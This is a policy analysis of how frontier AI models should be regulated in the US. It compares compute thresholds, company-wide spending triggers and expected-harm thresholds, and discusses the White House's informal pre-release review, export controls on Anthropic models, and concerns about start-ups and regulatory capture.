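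Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. ARI's proposal would let senior officials stop a model before going to court. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to do so. Being able to act before a hearing matters most when a developer publishes its model's weights, since it can't take them back afterwards.

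### What the White House already controls

Congress has not given anyone the power to license AI models. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of how well a model can hack. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

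Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

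The centre regularly criticises the administration, but people elsewhere in politics agree with it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the foundation, had advised the Trump White House on AI. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not approve releases, but it also cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now choosing which companies could use the newest models.

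Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system that lacked a statute. That may be right, but export controls have a statute, and when a company agrees to a request, a court has nothing to strike down. So the White House can delay a release and influence who gets early access without a licensing law, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. This power does not seem to have amounted to a lasting ban, since Anthropic made a later version, Fable 5.2, generally available in November.

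Outsiders can't tell how the administration decides what to review. It finished its framework in August but had still not published it in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. On 29 September the heads of several large developers signed an accord with Trump, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office.

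The White House has in effect adopted prior review based on possible harm. Its trigger is in one way better than Congress's, because the agency tests what a model can do instead of counting the calculations that went into it. But developers can't see the threshold, and rivals and the public can't check whether officials applied it evenly.

### Why compute misses dangerous models

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable, and so more dangerous. They worked tolerably while developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly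 fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later in September 2024.

The problem now extends beyond small models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high, so a regulator who suspected a model of exceeding the threshold might have been wrong.

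Anthropic probably remains covered in California, because the law applies to any developer that has ever trained a model above its threshold. But developers must publish a report at release only for models above that threshold, so many of the year's Claude models may not have needed one, though Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of these models, along with more models that nobody is worried about.

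Even the number of operations used to train a model is open to argument. In an invented example, a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on its main training run, 2 × 10^25 on further training, and 3 × 10^25 to generate practice problems for the model. It loses another 10^25 when a run crashes and has to restart. The total is 8 × 10^25 if the law counts only the successful training and 1.2 × 10^26 if it counts everything. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions of this kind and warn that developers may have an incentive to exploit the ambiguity and keep their models just below the threshold.

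Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute in 2024 as a good first filter, because a developer knows the figure before training starts and can measure it cheaply. They would use it to pick out models for closer review, and base each model's safeguards on that review. ARI also supports using compute, though it admits that compute is an imperfect proxy. It wants the regulator to review the figure on a fixed cycle, then replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Kaplan's statement suggests that the replacement is already due.

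### Regulating the company

Ball and the legal scholar Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, meaning rules triggered by features of a company rather than of a single product. In their example, a law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company's budget is easier to audit than a training run, and the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the list of frontier models.

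Supporters of company-wide rules argue mainly that some risks do not come from the properties of any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, or combine a model that acts skilfully on its own but knows little biology with a weaker one that knows a good deal. Rules for the whole company can cover all of these cases, as well as models used only internally, which a rule triggered by release would miss.

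Some proponents of stricter review compare AI developers with banks. The government can approve a drug once because its form is fixed, but a bank's products depend on how the bank manages its risks from day to day, so the government supervises the bank itself. It supervises large banks more closely. ARI uses the same model and wants a standing team of examiners at each developer, like the Federal Reserve's teams at the biggest banks.

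Bank regulation also shows that a firm just below a size threshold can still do a lot of damage. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the toughest federal standards automatically applied to a bank from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the government considered the failure dangerous enough to protect every depositor, including those above the insurance limit.

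### A cheap model from a small firm

A spending trigger for stricter review could miss a small company with a dangerous model. How soon such a company could appear depends on how fast the cost of building a model with a given ability falls.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 70 million hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year.

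| | Compute needed for the same ability | Cost at 2023 chip prices |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | $140 million |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |

After two years, a company could match the original model for less than 1% of the spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustration. It would also escape both parts of ARI's test and fall below the European threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has already done something like this. In December 2024 it released a model that rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, and reported that the final training run cost under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but the company's budget was still far smaller than those of American frontier developers.

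Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that this matters less than it seems. They think the main purpose of regulating the frontier is to learn about new dangers early, and large developers will have found those dangers before small firms catch up. If a large developer finds that its model can break into a common kind of software, the software's makers have a year or two to repair it before cheap copies of the model appear. This answer works for hacking, where defenders can use the time, but poorly for biology, because nobody can patch the human body and a warning does not bind a small firm that later publishes a model with the same ability.

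A law could cover that gap with a power to name particular developers. The European Commission can already designate a model for stricter rules even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, using factors such as its abilities and how many businesses use it. Few triggers are based on the number of users, which is odd because the harm from a fault depends so much on how many people rely on the product. The EU does count users for online platforms, which face extra duties above 45 million monthly users. A spending trigger probably covers the most widely used models anyway, because popular services are expensive to run and improve.

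### Setting the line by expected harm

Regulators could instead base the threshold on expected harm, as the FAA does for rockets. A developer would face stricter review when the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size exceeded a set figure.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and that a success would kill 1,000 people on average. The expected toll is 10 × 0.00001 × 1,000, or 0.1 deaths a year. A regulator requires strict review for any model that would add more than another 0.1, which means more than doubling each person's chance of success. The regulator is considering two models. A large developer trained the first with 3 × 10^26 operations and taught it to refuse most questions about pathogens. A small developer trained the second with 2 × 10^25 operations and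 published its weights.

| | Large developer's model | Small developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the model's help | 1.5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Deaths added per year | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP? | Yes | No |
| Above the expected-harm line? | No | Yes |

The compute threshold flags the wrong model, while the expected-harm threshold flags the right one if its inputs are correct. But nobody knows how many people try each year. If 100 do instead of ten, every death figure is ten times higher and both models cross the expected-harm threshold.

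Applying the FAA's launch limit to AI releases would be harsher still. If the limit counted only accidents that kill or seriously injure 50 people, a developer could release a model only if the chance of such an accident was below one in 500,000. AI developers also have no data about misuse comparable to the failure rates and population maps that rocket companies have.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. So they would have companies decide how much risk is too much, use that to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and then mostly test for those abilities. In the example, the test would be whether the model more than doubles volunteers' success on a harmless laboratory task that stands in for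 the real one. A developer can run that experiment, and an outsider can repeat it. The result still depends on guesses about how many people would try and how many would die, but those guesses are stated openly in one place.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities trigger the law, developers have a reason not to look for them. The simplest answer is to require testing before anyone knows what it will find. A low compute threshold, such as the European 10^25 operations, could trigger a short set of standard tests, and the results could decide who faces full review. Company-wide rules would apply to the biggest spenders whatever the tests showed. This approach would have covered the small developer in the example and, if they used more than 10^25 operations, most of the Claude models that Kaplan described. It would miss a firm that matched those models two years later with 3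 × 10^24 operations, unless the regulator kept lowering the threshold or could name the firm directly.

### Start-ups and shutting out rivals

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known objection to these laws in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. His objection is both that the rules cover small firms and that large firms want them to.

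The triggers already exempt nearly every start-up. Most buy access to someone else's model or adapt one, and never train a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations. California's heavier duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out. Some firms have little revenue but enough investors' money for a training run that cost about $140 million at 2023 prices. In California, these firms mainly have to publish a report when they release a model and report serious incidents. They also have much less to lose than Google if something goes wrong, which by Shavell's reasoning is a case for reviewing them.

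The complaint gets stronger with time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a run of 10^26 operations will cost $35 million in four years, and ordinary companies will start to cross a threshold that legislators set for the largest ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded the same criticism of SB 1047, that it could cover routine development while missing small models made dangerous by better methods. The bill's sponsor had already added a condition that training cost at least $100 million. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan would let officials change the threshold, which solves the problem if they change it for good reasons.

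When the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable in 2026, every small company that had built a product on the model lost access to it. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned that developers' main products could now disappear with little notice, under criteria the public had never seen. A published rule with a known compute threshold would be easier for a small firm to plan around than controls like these.

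Some evidence supports the second complaint. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation, according to ARI, and companies rarely draft laws against their own interests. But the heaviest state duties spare smaller rivals, and the large developers also seem to be pushing for weaker rules. Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although the company said it would rewrite that wording. This fits Moss and Carpenter's view that industries now mostly try to weaken rules.

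Rivals have more to fear from decisions made in private. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one his family has invested in, release its own. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did, because the framework is secret and the White House says it approves nothing.

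### Whether a good record counts

The AI laws in force in the EU and California, New York's coming regime, and the main provisions that Restrepo lists for the FRONTIER Act do not reduce a developer's duties for good behavior. The closest provision is in the European code, which exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is about as safe as an earlier one, regardless of who developed the model.

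This is sensible for now. If a developer has made 30 releases without a catastrophe, the rule of three implies only that the chance of one is below about one in ten per release. A safe record with last year's models is also weak evidence about a new model that can do things they could not.

A bad record can add scrutiny under several of the proposals. In ARI's plan, a safety incident or a whistleblower's complaint can lead to an extra examination. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the FRONTIER Act to include new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). His change would apply to developers generally, including those with no such incident.

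ARI would eventually let private verifiers take over some of the government's examinations, but only in areas where the regulator had certified that there were enough qualified verifiers. The change would apply to every developer at the same time, and officials would still do some of the examinations themselves.
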